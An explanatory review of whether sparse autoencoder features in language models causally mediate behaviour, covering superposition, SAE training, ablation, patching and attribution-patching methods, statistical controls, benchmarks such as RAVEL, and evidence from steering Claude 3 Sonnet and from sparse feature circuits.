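# Do sparse autoencoder features cause what a language model does, and does the answer change with model size?

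## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what it would mean for its features to cause behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. That activity consists of long vectors of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites each vector as a short list of active "features" from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many of these features seem to match human concepts, such as apostrophes or Portuguese text. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it computes its outputs.

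A feature may look like a concept without being a step in the model's computation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. An internal concept of toxicity may have caused the refusal, or something that merely accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group, may have caused it. Only in the first case would we expect the model to keep refusing the right requests in new situations.

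### Transformers, neurons and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, whose units are called neurons, process each position separately. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token,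 and a further step converts the scores into probabilities. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Interpreting such a network one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are an even worse starting point. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that connect to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect a coordinate to be more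 meaningful than any other direction.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore give each property of the text its own direction and represent far more properties than it has neurons. Because these directions overlap slightly, one property's presence also registers faintly along the directions for others, which is called interference. If each property is rare, few are present together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out the faint signals. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, which is why it seems to respond to unrelated things.

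Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network that had to fit five properties into two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A later survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adds that a property stored in this way is useful only to the extent that something can read its value back despite the interference. This bears on causation because a property that later layers cannot read back cannot affect the output.

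Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive properties, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces this error, so it favours the neuron that fires for two properties.

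### The autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock. An SAE attempts this with two matrices. Let *x* be an activation vector with *n* entries, for instance the residual stream after some layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two halves as

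$$\text{encoder:}\quad f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{decoder:}\quad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

For each of *M* features, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of *x*, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The result, *f*ᵢ(*x*), is the activation of feature *i*. The decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed vector *d*ᵢ, the feature's decoder direction, then sums the products and adds a second bias to get x̂, an approximate copy of *x*. The difference, *x* − x̂, is the reconstruction error. The dictionary width *M* is much larger than *n*, yet typically far fewer than *n* features are active at once. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call the dictionary entries "latents", to distinguish them from the properties that the language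 model may represent. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume without proof that the entries correspond to those properties.

Training adjusts the matrices, over billions of activation vectors, so as to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance measures how inaccurate the copy is. *S* grows with the number or size of the active features, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy the trainer will give up to have fewer of them. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and width, fewer active features usually mean a worse copy. The main SAE variants differ in how they limit the number of active features.

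- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), which has the side effect of shrinking the activations that remain.
- TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest values and discard the others, so they need no penalty term.
- JumpReLU SAEs discard every value below a threshold that training sets separately for each feature, and penalise the count of active features (L0).

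A good score on this objective does not by itself show that an SAE's features reflect structure in the model or affect its output. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, because it would have a direction for every possible vector, yet it would reveal no structure. The objective also contains no term for what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. Until someone runs that check, Mueller and colleagues are right to class SAEs as correlational. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) goes further and treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without labels. A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property off the activations,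 and it can be accurate even if the model never uses that property.

### Model size, capability and dictionary width

Discussions of "scaling" SAEs conflate model size, capability and dictionary width, which can vary separately. Model size is the number of parameters (trained numbers) in the language model under study. Capability is what that model can do, which depends on its training as well as its size, so a recent small model can outperform an older large one. Dictionary width is a property of the autoencoder, so researchers can change it without changing the language model.

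Comparing features across model sizes is harder when dictionary width also changes. For one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the Gemma Scope collection contains dictionaries of seven widths, from about 16,000 features to about a million. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it has only one width, about 131,000, at three layers. Comparing the small model's widest dictionary with the large model's would mean comparing a model with one more than ten times its size, using a dictionary about one-eighth as wide for the larger model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features, so if features seem to have less effect in a large model, its dictionary may be too narrow. The models they compared also shared one architecture and training setup, so the larger ones were presumably more capable,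 and the comparison does not separate the effects of size and capability.

### Mediation

To say that a feature *mediates* a behaviour is to say that the effect of the input on the output runs through it. The input sets the feature's value, that value changes the output, and someone who blocks or supplies the value thereby blocks or supplies the effect. Mueller and colleagues measure the part of such a chain that leads from the mediator to the output with the indirect effect:

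$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here *m* is a measure of the output, such as a logit. The mediator *z* has the value *z*₁ when the model runs undisturbed on the input *x*, and "do" means that the experimenter sets *z* to another value, *z*₂.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, a feature that was active mostly on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream (an ablation, with *z*₂ at or near zero) lowered the logit for "s", the token that completes "let's", more than any other. The apostrophe therefore activates the feature, which raises the score for "s". But the ablation lowered some 12,000 logits, and the paper plots only those that fell by more than 0.1. The paper also reports other apostrophe features, for contexts such as "they'll"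 and "don't", so no single feature in the dictionary represents the apostrophe in general.

The causal chain from input to feature to output can fail at either link. A feature may track the input faithfully while nothing downstream depends on it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, shows the opposite failure, in which a feature's decoder direction can be exactly right while the encoder never activates the feature when the property is present. Adding that direction to the model's activations might well change the output, but the input would never change the output through that feature.

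### Four claims about a feature

"The feature causes the behaviour" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from switching between those meanings. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) separate claims of association, control, sufficiency and use. One of their examples is a feature in a small Gemma model that tends to be active when a question names a film, song, city or basketball player the model has no facts about. The feature might explain why the model declines to answer.

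*Association* means that the feature tracks a concept. Its activation distinguishes unfamiliar names from familiar ones, including names that weren't used to choose the feature. Association concerns only how the feature responds to inputs.

*Control* means that editing the feature changes the behaviour. The usual evidence is steering, which adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream. When the multiple is large enough, the model declines far more often. The size of the multiple matters because steering can push the feature well beyond the values it takes on ordinary inputs. In the original experiments on this feature, the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. An edit that large may activate downstream pathways that play no part when the model runs without steering.

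Features that steer a model's writing towards a concept are also harder to find than features that detect the concept, even for human experts. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the best match to each of 20 concepts, and compared their choices with features that human experts had selected. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 at distinguishing texts about the concept from lookalikes, while the experts' features scored 98.92. The best agent scored only 31.47 at steering the model's writing towards the concept, and the experts' features scored 57.75.

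*Sufficiency* is the claim that the feature's natural value is enough to produce the behaviour. The test runs the model on two matched questions, one about an unfamiliar film and one about a familiar film, and copies the feature's value from the first run into the second (a form of patching). Che and Li report the fraction of the natural difference between the two runs that the copied value reproduces. In an invented example, the model declines 70% of questions about unfamiliar films and 10% of those about familiar ones. If the copied value raises the 10% to 25%, it has reproduced 15 of the 60 percentage points, a sufficiency strength of 0.25. A strength of 1 would mean that it reproduces the whole difference.

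*Use* means that the model's computation depends on the feature. One test is to copy the feature's value in the other direction and measure what fraction of the declining disappears. Another is to disturb the model at an earlier layer, restore only the feature, and measure what fraction of the lost behaviour returns. Che and Li take the larger of the two fractions, because either test can miss a real dependence. Removing one component may change nothing if others carry the same information, even though restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs several components together, removing one has a large effect, but restoring only one may have none.

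Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which the effect would have occurred if the cause had, and would not have occurred if the cause had not. Sufficiency corresponds roughly to the first condition and use to the second. A claim of mediation requires both, whereas most of the early enthusiasm for SAEs rested on association and control.

Researchers draw different conclusions from the evidence so far. Some think the model's own computation passes through features, at least in the cases they have traced from input to output. Others treat features as ways to change the model's behaviour and hold that each feature's effect has to be measured, since, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues, activation evidence alone does not establish a causal contribution. The most sceptical view is that a dictionary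 of features is one of many possible descriptions of the activations. Bricken and colleagues left that possibility open in 2023, and it looks more serious now that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has found a model's ordinary MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features.

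## How researchers test whether a feature has an effect

In nearly all causal tests of SAE features, researchers run the model on a prompt, change the feature's activation partway through, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. The tests differ mainly in the new activation value, and the choice of value limits what the result can show.

One small example will serve for all of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, study how a model picks a verb to match its subject, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let *m* be the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. On the plural prompt *m* is 3.8, and on the singular prompt it is −2.2. One feature looks like a detector of plural subjects, with an activation of 4 on the plural prompt and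 1 on the singular. If everything else in the plural run stays fixed, *m* depends on that activation, *f*, in this way:

$$m(f) = -1 + 2f - 0.2f^2 \qquad (0 \le f \le 4)$$

A real experimenter does not know this curve and can only find points on it by running the model.

For *m*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend a measure roughly linear in the logits, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. If "are" and "is" were the only candidates, a drop in *m* from 1 to −1 would cut the probability of "are" from 73% to 27%, while an equal drop from 6 to 4 would cut it only from 99.8% to 98.2%.

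### Changing one feature and nothing else

Marks and colleagues write an activation vector as the sum of the features' contributions, the decoder bias and the reconstruction error, ε(*x*). To set feature *i* to a value *c*, the experimenter changes one term of that sum:

$$x' = \hat{x} + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x) = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

Adding the error back leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Without the error, the model would run on the SAE's approximate copy, and its output would change even if the experimenter edited no feature. That change can be large. In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, the residual-stream SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained captured 85–96% of the variance in the activations, but running the model on the SAEs' copies still raised its next-token loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. An increase of that size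 could easily exceed the effect of a single feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* instead compares two runs on the copy, one with the feature and one without. Both runs lack the same error, so they differ only in the feature. But the SAE has already disturbed the model in both runs, and later layers may respond to the feature differently as a result. Error-preserving ablation measures the feature's effect in the model as it normally runs.

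Even this edit isolates only one term of the sum, and that term may not correspond to a single property of the text. Decoder directions overlap, so removing one feature's contribution also changes the values that later layers receive along neighbouring directions. The experimenter also has to choose which token positions to edit, because the SAE encodes each position separately.

### Zero and mean ablation

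Zero ablation sets *c* = 0. In the example, *m* falls from 3.8 to −1, an effect of −4.8. (Marks and colleagues subtract the unedited result from the edited one, the reverse of the order that Mueller and colleagues use, so a negative effect here means that the feature was supporting "are".)

The usual objection to zeroing a feature is that zero may be an unnatural value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model's components, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zeroing a component typically produces activations unlike those that occur in training. The objection is weaker for SAE features, which are zero on most inputs. Still, this feature may never be zero when the prompt has an obvious plural subject.

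Mean ablation sets *c* to the feature's average over a reference set of prompts. If that set contains equal numbers of singular and plural prompts like these two, the average is 2.5, *m* falls to 2.75 and the effect is only −1.05. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the two ablations differ because mean ablation deletes information that varies across the reference prompts but keeps what they have in common. In the example, both prompts activate the feature to at least 1, perhaps because both mention a person. Zero ablation removes this shared activation too. The result of mean ablation therefore depends on the reference set. Over general text, where this feature is usually off, the average would be close to zero and the two ablations would have nearly the same effect.

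An average can also be a value the feature never takes, as 2.5 is here. Resample ablation avoids this by copying in values from other real inputs, one at a time, and averaging the resulting *effects*. Half the copied values would be 4, which changes nothing, and half would be 1, which lowers *m* by 3.0. The average effect is therefore −1.5, compared with −1.05 for mean ablation. The two differ because the change in *m* is not proportional to the change in *f*.

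A large ablation effect shows that the output depended on the feature's contribution in that run. A small effect is harder to interpret because other parts of the model may carry the same information.

### Steering by addition and by fixing a value

Steering by addition gives the feature's direction the same push everywhere, whatever the feature's activation was:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The alternative is to fix the activation at a chosen value *c*, using the ablation formula with *c* in place of zero. This gives the feature the same final activation on every prompt, whereas addition changes its activation by the same amount on every prompt. In the example, adding 3 would raise the feature from 1 to 4 on the singular prompt and from 4 to 7 on the plural one, and 7 may be higher than the feature ever goes on ordinary text. Fixing it at 4 would raise it by 3 on the singular prompt and leave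 it unchanged on the plural one.

Either kind of steering tests whether changing a feature can change the model's output, but doesn't show whether the model normally uses that feature. The result is hard to assess unless the researcher reports the size of the change relative to both the feature's highest natural activation and the length of the residual stream vector.

### Patching between paired prompts

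Patching takes *c* from a run on another prompt. For a clean prompt and a paired prompt that differs in one respect, the indirect effect becomes

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(f_i = f_i(x_{\text{patch}}))\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Copying the feature's value from the singular run, 1, into the plural run lowers *m* from 3.8 to 0.8. This effect of −3.0 is half of the 6.0 difference between the two unedited runs, so on this pair the feature can account for about half of the model's response to the plural. One advantage of patching is that the model really produced the copied value. Patching also leaves unchanged whatever the two prompts share, which is why its effect is smaller than that of zero ablation. But a feature with the same value on both prompts will show no effect, however much the model relies on it.

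Copying in the other direction, as Che and Li do to test sufficiency, can give a different result. Suppose copying the value 4 into the singular run raises *m* only from −2.2 to −1.0, a fifth of the gap. The later layers may respond strongly to this feature only when other signs of a plural are present.

### The gradient shortcut

Each edit described so far needs its own run of the model, and there may be far too many candidates to test one by one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. A patching experiment can skip features that have the same value in both runs, but many still remain.

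Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The gradient of *m* gives the rate at which *m* would change if each entry of an activation vector changed very slightly. One backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, gives it for every layer and token position. The gradient's dot product with *d*ᵢ is the rate for feature *i*, so the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \big(\nabla_x m \cdot d_i\big)\,\big(c - f_i(x)\big)$$

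Computing this number for every component takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass. The software has to treat the reconstruction error as a constant. If it recomputes the error as *x* − x̂, an equal and opposite change in the error cancels any change in a feature, so every feature's gradient is zero.

In the example, the slope of *m* at the feature's original value of 4 is 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.4. The estimated effect of patching is therefore 0.4 × (1 − 4) = −1.2, but the true effect is −3.0. The estimate is too small because the curve is nearly flat at 4 and gets steeper as the feature falls.

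Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the old value and the new one:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = (c - f_i)\cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{f_i + \frac{k}{N}(c - f_i)}$$

Marks and colleagues use ten points. With ten points in the invented example, the estimates come close to the true effects:

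| Edit | Feature set to | *m* after the edit | True effect | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.00 | −4.80 | −1.60 | −4.48 |
| Mean ablation | 2.5 | 2.75 | −1.05 | −0.60 | −1.01 |
| Patching | 1 | 0.80 | −3.00 | −1.20 | −2.82 |

The single gradient is least accurate for the largest edit. It can also lead researchers to overlook a feature like this one, because the feature's estimated effect may be smaller than that of features that matter less but are on a steeper part of their curves.

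### When the linear estimate fails

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching misses real effects. The first is saturation, the flat curve in the example, which they observe in attention layers when an attention weight is close to its limit. The second is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component may raise *m* by 5 directly and lower it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1 (these numbers are also invented). If the indirect effect is estimated at −5 instead of −4, the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to rank components, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones, which removes false alarms. To look for missed effects, they patch random groups of the remaining components and derive a statistical bound on how large any missed effect could be.

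Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps in the later layers. They add a second-order term, which for a single feature is half the curvature of *m* times the square of the change. In the example, this term is ½ × (−0.4) × 9 = −1.8, which changes the estimate from −1.2 to −3.0. This matches the actual effect exactly only because the invented curve is quadratic.

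An estimate is also suspect when the second-order term is large relative to the original estimate. Zhang and Wang flag estimates at a ratio of 0.3, and the ratio in the example is 1.5. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Without the correction, important components can be ranked too low. For one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) in GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect 4.4-fold and ranked the head 27th in importance, while real patching ranked it 7th.

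These errors depended more on the task than on the size of the model. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. On factual recall, it was between 42% and 69% in five models of 410 million to 9 billion parameters, with no steady trend with size. On a task about names, it was between 15% and 22% in models of 124 million to 8 billion parameters. But checking takes more compute in larger models. Applying integrated gradients to each head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

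Most of these figures are for attention heads and MLP components. For SAE features, Marks and colleagues compared estimates with exact effects in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Attribution patching was accurate in most places but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients improved the estimates considerably. Zhang and Wang leave scaling their correction to SAE features to future work, so a gradient-based ranking of features in a large model still needs to be checked with actual interventions.

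### Controls

Suppose that ablating the plural feature lowers *m* by 4.8. Ablating any feature of that size might have done the same, so researchers usually compare the result with ablations of random features from the same dictionary. They match these to the plural feature in how often they are active, because ablating a feature that is active on every other token can disturb the output in many more places than ablating one that is active once in ten thousand. They also match the size of the activations, because the length of the edit is the change in activation times the length of the decoder direction. The matched features should also be active on the test prompts, since ablating a feature that is already at zero does nothing. For steering, the push along each matched direction should be as long as the push along the plural feature's direction. A random vector of that length is a weaker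 control, because ordinary activations may hardly vary along it and later layers may not respond to it.

Testing every feature in a dictionary also risks many false positives. With 16,384 features and a 5% threshold, about 820 would pass even if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.000003. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. Matched controls alone cannot meet the Bonferroni threshold in practice, because a candidate that has a larger effect than all of 1,000 controls has a *p*-value of only about 0.001.

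A researcher can use one set of prompts to narrow the dictionary to, say, 20 candidate features and then test only those 20 on held-out prompts, which raises the corrected significance threshold to 0.0025. The held-out prompts should also differ in wording and subject matter. Marks and colleagues found that components in the early layers typically handle specific tokens, so an effect found on sentences about teachers may not carry over to sentences about managers.

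The last control is a check on general fluency. An edit that makes the model incoherent will also make it stop refusing requests or choosing the right verb, so researchers who measure only one of these behaviours cannot distinguish a specific effect from general damage. To measure the damage, they can calculate the change in next-token loss on unrelated text, or have readers or another model rate the edited model's writing. They can then compare features at settings that do equal damage. Without this check, the feature that appears to affect a behaviour most may be the one that most damages the model's other abilities.

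### A benchmark with supervised features

Controls can show that a feature does more than chance would predict, but not how close it comes to the best possible feature for a task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) measures this using a task whose workings researchers had already studied in detail. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads mostly responsible for this and three pieces of information that they pass along: the repeated name, the other name and which of the two comes first.

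Because the experimenters write the prompts, they know all three for every sentence and can build a dictionary from them directly. The vector for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{other name} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Researchers reconstruct the model's activation on a prompt by adding the overall average and the three vectors that apply to that prompt. They then use this supervised dictionary as a standard for SAEs in two kinds of test.

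One kind of test treats each reconstruction as a whole. To test sufficiency, researchers run the model on the reconstructions and measure how much of its usual logit difference between the two names remains. To test necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the model still does well, the error must contain information that the SAE missed. ReLU SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests, while those trained on general web text did not.

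The other kind of test measures control. Experimenters try to change one piece of information, such as a name from John to Mary, by removing one feature and adding another. They count the edit as accurate if the model's next token is the same as when they patch in the real activation from a prompt with the new name. They also measure how much of the original reconstruction the edit removed. This second measure guards against a trivial solution in which a dictionary has one feature for every combination of names and order, so that swapping a feature replaces all the information at once instead of isolating one piece. ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs and another newer design, gated SAEs, came close to it, especially when the experimenters chose features by how near they brought the activation to its target rather than by their apparent meanings. SAEs with decoder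 directions frozen at their random starting values did significantly worse than trained ones, so training had found something useful.

This is good evidence that SAE features *can* separate information that a model uses. But it covers only one small model and one sentence template, and SAEs trained on that template did better than SAEs trained on general text. Most of the SAEs that researchers download and apply to new questions are trained on general text.

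### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. In one test, the experimenter gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the supposed continent features with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. For the prompt "People in Paris speak", the same replacement should leave the answer as French.

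The *cause* score is the fraction of prompts on which the target attribute changes as intended, and the *isolation* score is the fraction on which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

On prompts that the model answers correctly, an edit with no effect would score 0% for cause and 100% for isolation, which average to 50%. A middling average is therefore hard to interpret without the two separate scores. The benchmark has separate test sets for new entities and new sentence templates.

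In Llama 2 7B, features from an SAE scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new templates. Replacing the entire activation scored 40.5% and 39.5%. The best method, which learns a set of directions from the benchmark's own interventions, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. Some of that gap reflects how the methods were compared. Huang and colleagues chose SAE features with a classifier that predicts the attribute from activations, which tests for association, whereas the best method selects directions by their effects. They also ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back, and acknowledge that this makes the method less faithful to the original model. A perfect score may not be possible, since none of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, which suggests that the model itself links the two.

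SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a later version of RAVEL that chooses features by their effects. It learns which features an edit needs to include. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* applied this version to the country attribute in Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 65,000 features. The procedure selected 12,900 features from a ReLU SAE and 2,828 from a TopK SAE. With so many features selected, a RAVEL score measures their combined effect, and a single feature may contribute almost nothing.

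## The case that features are working parts of the model

Some researchers think features are steps in a language model's computation. Most of the evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and the team behind sparse feature circuits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare features to the cells of an organism and "hypothesize that features form the basic units of computation inside models". They add that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

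Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature, decide what it represents, and predict how the model would behave if the feature were stronger or weaker. An SAE's training doesn't guarantee that the prediction will be correct. If it is, people who see features as working parts of the model think the simplest explanation is that later layers respond to the feature as a sign of the concept the researchers identified.

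### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024, researchers had mostly trained SAEs on small models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and the company did not disclose the model's size. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were.

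The best-known of these features represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the texts that activate it most strongly mention the bridge. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers fixed the feature at 10 times its highest natural activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering with another feature, for transit infrastructure, made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. The researchers had labelled both features from the texts that activate them, and the labels also predicted how steering would change the model's behaviour on prompts that don't activate the features.

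A feature for errors in code gave a more demanding test because raising it and lowering it both changed the model's output in the expected way. The feature responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, to similar bugs in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Holding the feature at a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code. Holding it at a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. In one case the model also rewrote the code correctly, though Templeton and colleagues note that the rewrite depended on details of the prompt.

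The researchers typically set a feature to between −10 and 10 times its maximum, and interesting results usually required values outside the range they had observed on ordinary text. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues suspect that large values are necessary because several related features are normally active together, so changing only one requires a larger value to compensate for the others. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by steering the whole group at natural strengths.

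The researchers compared steering with features to a simpler method. For each of seven concepts, they took the average activation on one or two texts about the concept, subtracted the average on texts about something else, and steered with the difference. This worked about as well as the feature for two concepts. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature changed the output usefully. The comparison favours features because the simpler method had so few examples, and the researchers acknowledge that it might match or beat features if it had more.

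Steering shows only that features can control the output, but the researchers also ablated features that were active on ordinary prompts. One prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Sonnet completes correctly with "Sacramento". They ablated each active feature in turn and measured how far the logit for "Sacramento" fell relative to the logit for "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team he played for. A person would use the same concepts to work out the answer. Most of the five features were not especially active. For example, the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th.

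The effects also changed with the question. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but ablating the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. A feature that merely accompanied the topic of Kobe Bryant should have had about the same effect on both questions.

Templeton and colleagues call this "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With a different comparison token, the ablations sometimes identified features broadly related to trivia or geography. For some other prompts, they mostly identified features of the input or the output, with no recognisable steps in between, perhaps because those steps took place in layers the SAEs did not cover. The dictionaries were also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the widest dictionary.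 They also warned against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, for example, since a model can represent deception without acting deceptively.

### Sparse feature circuits

If features are working parts, researchers should be able to find the ones that produce a behaviour and show how they connect. Marks and colleagues did this for verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention layer, the output of every MLP layer and the residual stream after each layer. They then built a graph whose nodes were the features at every token position and the SAEs' reconstruction errors. They used integrated gradients to estimate each node's indirect effect on the choice of verb, and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold. They estimated the effect along each connection in a similar way and dropped the weak connections. The result is a circuit, a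 small part of the network that is supposed to account for the behaviour.

To test a circuit *C*, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*M*) is the score of the whole model and *m*(∅) is the score with every node set to its average. A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with no information about the particular sentence. On held-out sentences, feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half.

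That comparison is weaker than it looks because some of the nodes are reconstruction errors, and a single error node is a whole vector that may carry as much information as many features. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they removed the errors from the residual stream, performance fell sharply. In the opposite test, which avoids this problem, they left all the errors in place and ablated only a few nodes from the circuit, and the model could no longer do the task. Doing the same damage with neurons took hundreds of ablations. So for verb agreement in this small model, a small set of features was necessary, and a somewhat larger set was close to sufficient when combined with the error nodes.

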